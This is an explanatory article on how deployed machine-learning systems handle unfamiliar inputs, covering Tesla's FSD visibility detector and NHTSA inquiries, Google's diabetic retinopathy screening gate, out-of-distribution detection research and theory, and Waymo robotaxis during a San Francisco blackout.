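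These crashes cannot show how often the detector works, because investigators selected them for having gone wrong. The count may also be too low, since Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying all such crashes. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by model and driving mode, but not by weather, so even a complete answer would not give a crash rate in fog. NHTSA also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, which comes closer to measuring a robustness gap.

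The investigation has not established a defect. The July letter referred to an "alleged defect" and gave Tesla until 12 August to answer. Digital Trends (2026) still described the analysis as open in October, and by 5 December NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor a closure. The recall petition that NHTSA rejected that week concerned sudden acceleration, a separate matter (Teslarati, *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*, 2026).

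### Failure through a shared sensor

The public documents do not list the detector's inputs. But the July letter gives Tesla's names for two versions of it, "Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and FSD relies on cameras to see the road, so the detector very probably works from the same images as the driving network. This gives the two components a way to fail together:

1. Low sun shines into a camera, or dust fills the air, and part of the image loses contrast.
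2. A stopped car is in that part of the image. The driving network does not detect it and plans a path straight ahead.
3. The detector receives the same image. It has to distinguish a clear view of an empty road from a poor view of an occupied one.
4. If it classifies the view as clear, the driver gets no alert, and the car keeps driving as smoothly as before.

The probability that both components fail is

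P(both fail) = P(network misses the car) × P(detector gives no alert, given that the network misses the car)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network misses a stopped car in 2% of scenes with strong glare and the detector misses 10% of all such scenes. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.2% of these scenes. But if the detector misses 60% of the scenes in which the network fails, both fail in 1.2%, six times what an engineer who knew only the overall miss rates and assumed independence would estimate.

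A detector that shares the driving network's camera won't necessarily fail when the network does, because its task is easier. It only has to recognise that something could be hidden, not find the hidden car. For example, it can easily identify a completely white image, even though the network can't use that image to drive. The difficult cases are probably partial ones, such as thin fog that gradually shortens the view, or a patch of glare just large enough to cover one vehicle.

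The driver may be partly blinded too, since the sun that shines into a forward camera often shines into the driver's eyes. The driver can lower the visor or put on sunglasses, but sunglasses can prevent Tesla's cabin camera from checking that the driver is watching the road. According to the owner's manual, as described by Digital Trends, this check does not activate when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. Low sun could therefore impair the driving network, the detector, the driver and the check on the driver at the same time.

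Drivers also have to know that poor visibility can impair FSD. In the July letter, NHTSA observes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that this had happened, or that they had to intervene. It asks Tesla to explain 15 public statements, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions", a claim that gives drivers who believe it less reason to take over when fog appears.

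### How early a warning has to come

Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, towards a stopped vehicle in a dust cloud. Assume the system takes 1 second to detect the dust and alert the driver, an attentive driver takes 2 seconds to understand the alert and press the brake, and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second. These are round figures for illustration, not measurements of a Tesla.

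| Step | Distance travelled |
|---|---|
| Detection and alert | 29 × 1 = 29 m |
| Human reaction | 29 × 2 = 58 m |
| Braking to a stop | 29² / (2 × 7) = 60 m |
| Total | 147 m |

At 65 mph, 147 metres is about 5.1 seconds of driving. The dust therefore has to be detectable at least 5.1 seconds before the car would reach the stopped vehicle, and the alert has to come at least 4.1 seconds before. If the alert comes later than that, the car hits the vehicle at these speeds:

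| Alert given before the car would reach the vehicle | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 65 mph |
| 2 seconds | 65 mph |
| 3 seconds | 47 mph |
| 4 seconds | 12 mph |

NHTSA does not say how many seconds "immediately before" the crash means. Under these assumptions, an alert less than two seconds before impact cannot reduce the speed of the crash, though the driver might still swerve. Accuracy does not measure how early an alert comes, so a detector could flag every dangerous scene correctly and still prevent no crashes if each alert came only a second before impact.

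If distraction lengthens the driver's reaction time from 2 seconds to 4, the alert has to come 6.1 seconds ahead. A distracted driver could also easily miss a silent yellow message. According to the July letter, an update in 2024 changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, such as frequent false alarms that led drivers to ignore the alert, and NHTSA asks for the studies behind it.

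The agency also asks Tesla to break down the time between a visibility hazard coming into view and the system handing control to the driver, and asks whether the car brakes or slows down before the handover. Slowing early could help a great deal, because the car can react to the dust before anyone detects a vehicle inside it. At 40 mph, the total in the first table falls from 147 metres to about 77. A system that brakes by itself also avoids the two-second human reaction time, but it will sometimes brake for harmless haze with traffic close behind.

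At very low speeds, a car travels much less distance during the driver's two seconds of reaction time. In April 2026 NHTSA closed a separate investigation of a feature that lets owners move their Teslas remotely, after updates that, among other things, improved the detection of blocked cameras. Insurance Journal reports that the agency found the incidents too rare and too minor to justify further action.

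### A better detector, another sensor or a retrained network

Improving the detector is the quickest remedy to distribute, because Tesla can send software to cars already on the road. The driving network would still miss the same vehicles, but the driver would be warned sooner. Lowering the alert threshold would make the existing detector more sensitive but cause more false alarms, a trade-off common to all methods of scoring unfamiliar inputs. The only public indication of how much a better detector would help is Tesla's own estimate that the updated one might have affected three of the nine crashes. That is a very small sample, and by the same estimate the update would not have changed the other six.

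Adding a radar sensor deals with the shared weakness directly. Radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does, and sun glare does not affect radar. Radar can also measure the distance and speed of a vehicle that the cameras cannot see. A radar that controlled an emergency brake separately from the driving network would be a wrapper whose failures depended much less on the cameras. If Tesla instead fed the radar signal into the network, it would have to retrain the network.

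In an exchange with the news site Electrek (2026), Musk wrote that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" and that vision alone would be safer than vision with radar. This is a reasonable concern about a poor radar, which can make a car brake for obstacles that aren't there, and engineers then need a rule for handling conflicting readings. Electrek replies that high-resolution imaging radar is now widely available. Neither side gives crash data comparing the two designs. Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency calls it particularly relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras, and has asked for all related material. The document's contents are not public, so its title is not evidence that Tesla's engineers wanted radar back.

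Tesla's "direct photon-counting" would keep the same cameras but change how the software uses them. Tesla described it in April 2025 as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare, according to the NHTSA summary that closed the preliminary stage of the agency's investigation (2026). The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. That could recover the outline of a car that processing had washed out, but not light that dust had blocked or detail where the sun had saturated the sensor.

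Photon-counting might also create a new distribution shift if Tesla began giving raw measurements to a detector trained on processed pictures. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the detector's thresholds because of photon-counting, which cars have the feature, and whether photon-counting would have helped in the crashes under investigation.

Only retraining the driving network can reduce f's own error in poor visibility. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a small group of early users on 21 November 2026, with a wide release due in December. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos to improve generalisation. It reports that the rate of critical interventions improved 25-fold. The notes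 also list better speed handling in bad weather, which matters because stopping distance depends heavily on speed.

The 25-fold figure does not show how version 15 performs in glare, fog or dust, and the notes do not cover those conditions. For example, the previous version might have needed 100 critical interventions over some distance, two of them because of glare. If version 15 needs four over the same distance, and two are still because of glare, it has improved 25-fold overall but not at all in glare. The training on varied video is a plausible way to improve robustness, as training on varied data was for CLIP, but confirming this would require comparing the old and new versions in the same poor visibility.

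Retraining may also help some cars less than others. According to Teslarati, Musk said at Tesla's shareholder meeting in December that the older HW3 computer has about an eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor. This limits how large a network the older cars can run fast enough for driving.

### The Autopilot recall

Tesla has already tried to make drivers a better fallback in Autopilot, an older system that combines cruise control with automatic steering. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Agency Seeks Updated Responses from Tesla in Autopilot Probe* (2023) reports that four of 11 cars in earlier crashes gave no visual or audible alert during their last period on Autopilot.

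The agency later reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of these, it was visible for at least five seconds, more than the 4.1 seconds that an attentive driver needs in the example at 65 mph. But of 135 drivers whose responses investigators could identify, 82% did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

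These numbers show that many of the crashes were avoidable. The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, so Autopilot's checks had not kept them attentive. The numbers leave out drivers who braked in time to avoid a crash, so they do not show how often people fail as a fallback.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, without accepting NHTSA's analysis. The agency's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy, a software update. Tesla enlarged the attention alert on two models and moved it closer to the driver's line of sight. It made attention checks stricter just after a driver switches Autopilot on, and near traffic controls on roads other than highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week, and drivers could choose a simpler way to switch the system on. All five parts concern the driver's use of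 Autopilot, and none changes what the cameras can detect.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It had found 20 crashes in cars with the update installed. In preliminary tests with the camera obscured, its engineers could not identify any difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software. The simpler switch was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while driving.

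The crash counts do not establish whether the remedy worked. From August 2022 to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or roughly 18 a month. The 20 crashes after the update came in a little over four months, or fewer than five a month. These rates are not comparable because the update reached cars gradually, the later count was preliminary, and neither count accounts for how far people drove.

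In six of the 20 crashes, the car had lost traction on a slippery road. NHTSA had earlier found that cars in such crashes generally left their lane almost immediately, so a more prominent alert could do little to help. Tesla released a separate update to reduce these crashes, and NHTSA asked why that update was not part of the recall.

By January 2026 the recall software was on 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures delivery of the software, and NHTSA had announced no conclusion about its effectiveness by early December.

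Autopilot and FSD are different products, but both depend on an attentive driver. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a police car on a closed stretch of motorway in Fairfield, California, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they have not confirmed that it was active. FSD version 15 makes the attention camera work more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, which should help in low sun. It also makes the monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles, where a late warning leaves the driver the least room to stop.

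## Detectors that refuse unfamiliar inputs

Unlike a car in fog, a medical system that receives a blurred photograph can reject it and leave the case to a specialist, who may look at it days later. Google built this option into a neural network that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early.

Thailand had only 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to 10 weeks. Google's network was over 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within 10 minutes.

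In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that tried the system. They describe a tension between the image quality required by the system's thresholds and what clinics with few resources could produce. Nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. MIT Technology Review reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

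Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who could not easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs and were frustrated when they believed a rejected scan showed no disease. Slow internet connections made the delays worse. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* puts the upload time at 60 to 90 seconds per image.

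The team responded by having eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of automatically referring every patient whose image was rejected (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This saved some patients an unnecessary trip and required no change to the network.

The system judged image quality reasonably well, at least on older photographs from the national screening programme. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) sampled images whose readability the system and Thai graders disagreed about. Adjudicators sided with the system 70.9% of the time and with the graders 29.0%.

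### Accuracy in the clinics, and the programme since

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. As a safety measure, regional retina specialists also read every image. The table compares the system's readings and theirs with a reference standard set by a separate panel of specialists.

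| Vision-threatening retinopathy | Network | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients identified) | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity (share of other patients cleared) | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The network missed about 9 of every 100 patients with vision-threatening disease, and the specialists missed about 15. The network therefore kept most of its laboratory accuracy in ordinary clinics. The study referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines referrals for eye disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many resulted from refusals alone.

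*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a comment published with the study, calls several of the system's advantages "implied but unproven", including more objective decisions about which images are unreadable. It also points out that a referral helps only if the patient can get treatment.

The programme has since grown beyond the original clinics. In 2024 Google licensed the model to three companies that planned 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. Perceptra is to provide about 1 million of these in Thailand (Wang, 2025, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings*). By March 2026, partners in India, Thailand and Australia had used the model for over one million screenings (Hassidim and Chou, 2026, *Google Research at The Check Up*).

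The gate in these clinics checks for one known problem, poor photographs. Many researchers have tried to build more ambitious detectors that recognise any input unlike the training data, including kinds nobody anticipated.

### The softmax and energy scores

The cheapest detectors use numbers that a classifier already computes. For an input x, a classifier with K classes produces K numbers z_1, …, z_K, called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

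p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The class with the largest p_k is the network's answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using that largest value as a measure of familiarity:

maximum-softmax score = max(p_1, …, p_K)

In experiments, this score tended to be higher for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified or out-of-distribution ones. The detector refuses any input whose score falls below a threshold, and it needs no retraining.

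Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different summary of the same logits:

energy = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

A lower energy indicates a more familiar input. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) attributes this to ordinary training, which tends to push down the energy of the training examples.

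Here are both scores for a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck. The logits are invented.

| Output | Logits | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | −8.00 |
| Ambiguous | 2, 1.8, 1 | 0.457 | −2.78 |
| Confident, all logits 5 lower | 3, −3, −4 | 0.997 | −3.00 |
| Ambiguous, all logits 6 higher | 8, 7.8, 7 | 0.457 | −8.78 |

For the confident output, the sum of the exponentials is 2,981 + 7.4 + 2.7 = 2,991. The maximum-softmax score is 2,981/2,991 = 0.997, and the energy is −log(2,991) = −8.00. For the ambiguous output, the sum is 16.2, so the score is 7.4/16.2 = 0.457 and the energy is −2.78.

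Both scores separate the top two rows, and the other rows show where they differ. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax, because the common factor cancels. The softmax score therefore measures only how far the top class's logit is above the others, while the energy also reflects how strongly the network responds to the image. A photograph of a cat next to a dog might produce the last row, where two familiar classes have similarly high logits.

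In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar image and an out-of-distribution picture of a house number had nearly identical softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, so a threshold between those values would have told them apart. The energy score also did better overall in their experiments, though later comparisons have been less clear. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that simple methods such as maximum softmax still tend to match the best results, even on more sophisticated benchmarks.

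Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers in the last layer before the logits. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, calculates the average features of each class in the training data. It then measures how far a new input's features are from the nearest average, allowing for how much the features normally vary in each direction.

### What a threshold costs

Every score needs a threshold, and moving it exchanges one kind of mistake for another. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 photographs, and an engineer tries three thresholds for the maximum-softmax score. (These counts are also invented.)

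| Refuse if the score is below | Refused | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers refused | Error among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 28 | 72 | 12 | 7.5% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 65 | 35 | 85 | 4.1% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 90 | 10 | 310 | 1.7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 catches 25 more errors but refuses 225 more correct answers, or nine for each additional error caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a refusal does. In the Thai clinics, refusals did less harm once specialists began to review rejected images, so the same threshold became easier to justify.

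To compare detectors without choosing a threshold for each use, researchers mostly report two measures. The AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The miss rate at 95% acceptance, usually written FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. It is 95% for random guessing.

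Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, reduced the softmax score's miss rate from 34.7% to 4.3% in one test by smoothing the softmax and slightly altering each image before scoring it. Results on harder tests are much worse. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet and found that detectors based on logits, including maximum softmax and energy, missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

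This figure is worse in practice because unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 photographs are unfamiliar, a detector with a 60% miss rate catches 40 of them. It also refuses 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, or 495, so a person reviewing the refusals would see about 12 false alarms for each unfamiliar photograph it catches.

### Near and far

How well a detector works depends heavily on what the unfamiliar inputs are. A far-OOD input is clearly different in kind from anything in training, such as an aeroplane for a network that sorts cats from dogs. A near-OOD input is closely related to a known class, such as a wolf for the same network.

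Near-OOD inputs are hard to detect because a classifier learns only the distinctions that its training rewards. Li and colleagues trained a network that recognised aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network could separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and its features for the two animals almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

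However, human judgments of distance are an unreliable guide. The table lists some of Li and colleagues' other results.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs that fit several labels | ImageNet-OOD, photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes | AUROC of about 0.6 |
| ImageNet photographs | Pictures of striped textures | Close to guessing |
| MultiNLI, pairs of sentences to compare | SNLI, another set of sentence pairs | Over 95% missed |
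| MultiNLI | QNLI, questions paired with sentences | Over 92% missed |

A person can easily tell a striped pattern from an ordinary photograph of an object, but the logits gave detectors almost no information for separating the two. Detection depends on how far apart the inputs are in the network's own features, which an engineer cannot judge by looking at the pictures.

Larger networks help because they learn more varied features. To estimate how much room for improvement remains, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD images by their features. A real detector could not do this, because nobody has the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with features from a very large version of DINOv2, a model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly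 too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate some images that a linear one cannot. Practical detectors still fell well below the linear classifier.

Much of the remaining gap came from features that were irrelevant to the comparison. Using only the most relevant features improved the Mahalanobis detector by over 10 points on average. But the best features for recognising one unfamiliar dataset made the detector worse on others, so choosing them depends on knowing which kinds of unfamiliar input will appear.

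### Confidence under shift

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Calibration makes a threshold easy to interpret, because an engineer who accepts only answers with at least 90% confidence can expect at most about 10% of them to be wrong.

Distribution shift breaks this link. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on increasingly distorted test images. Calibration worsened with every method as the distortion grew, even when it had been good on the undistorted images. Ensembles, which combine the answers of several separately trained networks, held up best.

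The striped textures in the study by Li and colleagues are a more recent and more extreme case. The network's uncertainty on these pictures was indistinguishable from its uncertainty on ordinary ImageNet photographs. None of its 1,000 classes correctly describes a striped texture, so its accuracy on the textures is zero. If its confidence averaged 80% on both kinds of picture, it might be well calibrated on the photographs but would be overconfident by 80 percentage points on the textures.

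A detector can still work when miscalibration is milder. If a shift makes a network overconfident to a similar degree on every input, hard cases still score lower than easy ones, and an engineer with some labelled examples from the new conditions can choose a higher threshold. No threshold separates the textures from familiar photographs, because their scores overlap.

### Why no detector works everywhere

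Zhao's proof showed that training data cannot determine the right answers for inputs that never occur in training. A detector does not need those answers, because it only has to recognise that an input is new. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of a 2022 conference paper, proves that recognising new inputs is also impossible in general.

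In their setting, a learning algorithm sees n examples from a familiar distribution D_in and none from the unfamiliar distribution D_out. In use, inputs come from a mixture of the two. For a detector h, the error is

error(h) = (1 − α) × (share of D_in that h handles wrongly) + α × (share of D_out that h accepts)

where α is the weight of the unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable for a collection of pairs (D_in, D_out) if a single algorithm gets as close as we like to the best achievable error, on every pair in the collection, as n grows. The requirement that one algorithm must work for every pair makes the problem difficult.

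If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, the best way to treat an input that could come from either distribution depends on how common it is in D_out. The training data contain no information about that.

Detection can remain impossible even if the two never overlap. A small example, simpler than the published proofs, shows the idea. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and consider two worlds:

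- In the smooth world, familiar inputs can be any number in this range, all equally likely.
- In the speckled world, familiar inputs come from a million fixed values scattered across the range, and unfamiliar inputs come from another million values scattered between them.

A sample of 100 familiar inputs looks the same in both worlds. Suppose the algorithm learns to accept 70% of the range. In the smooth world it wrongly refuses 30% of familiar inputs, and in the speckled world it wrongly accepts about 70% of unfamiliar ones. Whatever share it accepts, the two error rates add up to about 100%, so one of them is at least about 50%. A much larger sample would reveal the speckled world because values would repeat. But for any sample size, there is a speckled world with too many values for the sample to reveal it.

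Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result and disprove a conjecture from the 2022 paper. They also distinguish two kinds of success. In the first, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every pair in the collection. In the second, an algorithm eventually succeeds on each pair, but no single number of examples is enough for all of them.

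| Assumption | Can an algorithm learn to detect? | Can one state the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, and nothing more | No | – |
| A gap of more than a known distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs fit in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and either the familiar or the unfamiliar distributions vary smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
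| No overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a region without holes or dents, with no single value having positive probability | Yes, given a continuous density | No |

The gap assumption, a mathematical version of far-OOD, is that unfamiliar inputs all lie more than a known distance from any training example. A very simple detector can therefore accept every input within that distance of a training example without accepting any unfamiliar ones. With enough examples, it accepts nearly all familiar inputs.

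The detector can need an enormous number of examples. If the familiar inputs fill a region ten times as wide as the gap, it needs roughly ten well-placed examples when each input is one number, but roughly ten billion when each input is ten numbers. A small colour photograph consists of about 150,000 numbers. Practical detectors therefore measure distance between a network's features, which are far fewer, but this brings back the problem of cats and dogs with overlapping features.

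Fang and colleagues found other settings in which detection is learnable. If the detector is a fully connected neural network and familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition in principle, but there are so many possible ones that the result is little help in practice. Detection can also be learnable if there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions and they satisfy a compatibility condition. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect a universal detector and should design different ones for different situations.

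These theorems concern the worst pair in a collection, so they do not predict failure on any particular dataset. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks because real data have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues make a more practical objection. A detector should establish whether an input comes from a different distribution, but detectors based on logits measure the network's uncertainty about the known classes, and detectors based on features measure how unusual the input's features are. Inputs from a different distribution often have these properties, but they need not, and familiar inputs can have them too. For example, a network that classifies cats and dogs can give an uncertain label to a picture of both, even though the sight is familiar. It could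 also confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other because the aeroplane has some feature that the network uses to tell dogs from cats.

A model can also answer unfamiliar inputs correctly, and users usually care about whether the answer is right. SNLI, in the earlier table, has the same task as MultiNLI, which is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, but its sentences come from photo captions. A model trained on MultiNLI can answer many of these correctly, so the 95% miss rate counts some sensible decisions to accept an input as failures. Accepting a QNLI input, however, is a real mistake, because the three labels do not fit its questions.

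The usual remedies help only in part. One is outlier exposure, in which developers add unfamiliar examples to the training data and train the network to be uncertain about them. In tests by Li and colleagues, this improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but it also made the model less robust, reducing its accuracy by over 10% on shifted images of known classes.

Another option is to train the network with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues did this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then correctly classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

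A third approach is to model the familiar data directly and refuse inputs to which the model assigns low probability. A one-dimensional example from the same study shows why this can fail even with a perfect model. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect model gives −2 and 2 the same probability, although −2 is almost certainly familiar and 2 probably is not. Refusing improbable inputs therefore gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating larger numbers as less familiar gives 0.92, but this would fall to 0.08 if the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2. The best detector depends on the unfamiliar data, which the model of familiar data does not describe.

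Ensembles have a similar weakness. Their members disagree about an input when the training data leave the right rule uncertain, and more data of the same kind reduces that uncertainty. In an experiment with a related method, which estimates uncertainty about the network's last layer, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew.

Lin and colleagues, who built OODBench, describe a shift in recent research from detecting new classes to detecting failures, where the detector should flag any input that the model gets wrong. This goal is closer to what users need, and it doesn't penalise a detector for accepting unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well. The theory still applies, because engineers don't know the labels for wholly new inputs when they build the detector. Li and colleagues add that for mild shifts, such as scans from another hospital, a model that handles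 the inputs well is often better than a detector that rejects them.

### A gate in a known setting

A detector can still be useful. A hospital needs one that works on retinal photographs from its own cameras, not one that recognises every possible kind of strange image, and experts can label examples of the blur and darkness that make such photographs unreadable. The theorems do not rule out a detector like this, and the wrong-question argument against it is weaker, because a diagnosis from an image too dark to show the retina is likely to be unreliable.

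The best evidence comes from India, where clinics used the same Google system. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined photographs of 4,537 patients from 45 sites in Tamil Nadu, taken between 2019 and 2023. On readable photographs, the system identified 97.0% of patients with severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stages, and correctly ruled out those stages in 96.4% of the others. Of the 146 patients with advanced retinopathy, it underestimated the disease in four but still rated them ill enough for a referral, so it missed none outright. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%.

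Conditions in India favoured the system. Its training data included images from Indian hospitals, and staff took up to three photographs of each eye, then used drops to widen the pupil if none was readable. The system still rejected 20.9% of the images when grading retinopathy, about the same share as in the Thai field study. Human graders found only 13.1% unreadable, so at least 351 of the 947 rejected images (37%) were clear enough for an expert to grade.

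Google chose this trade-off deliberately. Brant and colleagues explain that the threshold favours diagnostic accuracy by accepting only better images, and that each institution could in principle adjust it. The system rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger patients, possibly because of cloudy lenses and pupils that do not widen fully. Patients with rejected images were still referred to an ophthalmologist, so the rejections led to extra appointments rather than missed disease.

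About once a quarter, the researchers drew a random sample of roughly 400 images from all uses of the system for three ophthalmologists to grade. This let them notice if a new camera or a change in the patient population made the system less accurate, whether or not the gate reacted. The sample cannot show how much of the accuracy is due to the gate, because the main results cover only readable photographs. Running the diagnostic network on the rejected images that experts could grade would help show this. If the network got nearly all of them right, clinics could relax the threshold and spare many older patients a second appointment.

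## Waymo robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

When Google's retinal system rejects a photograph, the patient waits for an appointment, but a driverless taxi that needs a person's help may have to wait in the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. The car's software makes the driving decisions, but in an ambiguous situation it can send a question to a remote assistance agent. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents neither steer the cars nor watch them continuously, and the car decides whether to use an agent's answer. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

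Waymo wrote in its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) that agents take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer a car's question, and that cars resolve the vast majority of questions themselves before an agent replies. However, a car that asks for confirmation at a traffic signal that has lost power stays where it is until an agent responds.

### The evening of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of PG&E's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they should go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog and that the resulting delays added to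 congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm the number of requests rose well above normal. The filing does not explain the timing. Night falls at about that hour in late December, which may have made the intersections harder to interpret, or traffic may have built up.

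Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Nine minutes earlier, Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted the company's co-chief executive that a Waymo was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to a *San Francisco Chronicle* article reprinted by Mass Transit as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

The filing counts 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car needed outside help. Only 829 cars were in the area, and one car can stop several times, so some news reports were wrong to describe this as 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The total also includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

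CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the 63 as cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually. SFCTA's description fits the filing, since 4% of 1,593 is about 64. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way, so the number of blocked intersections is unknown.

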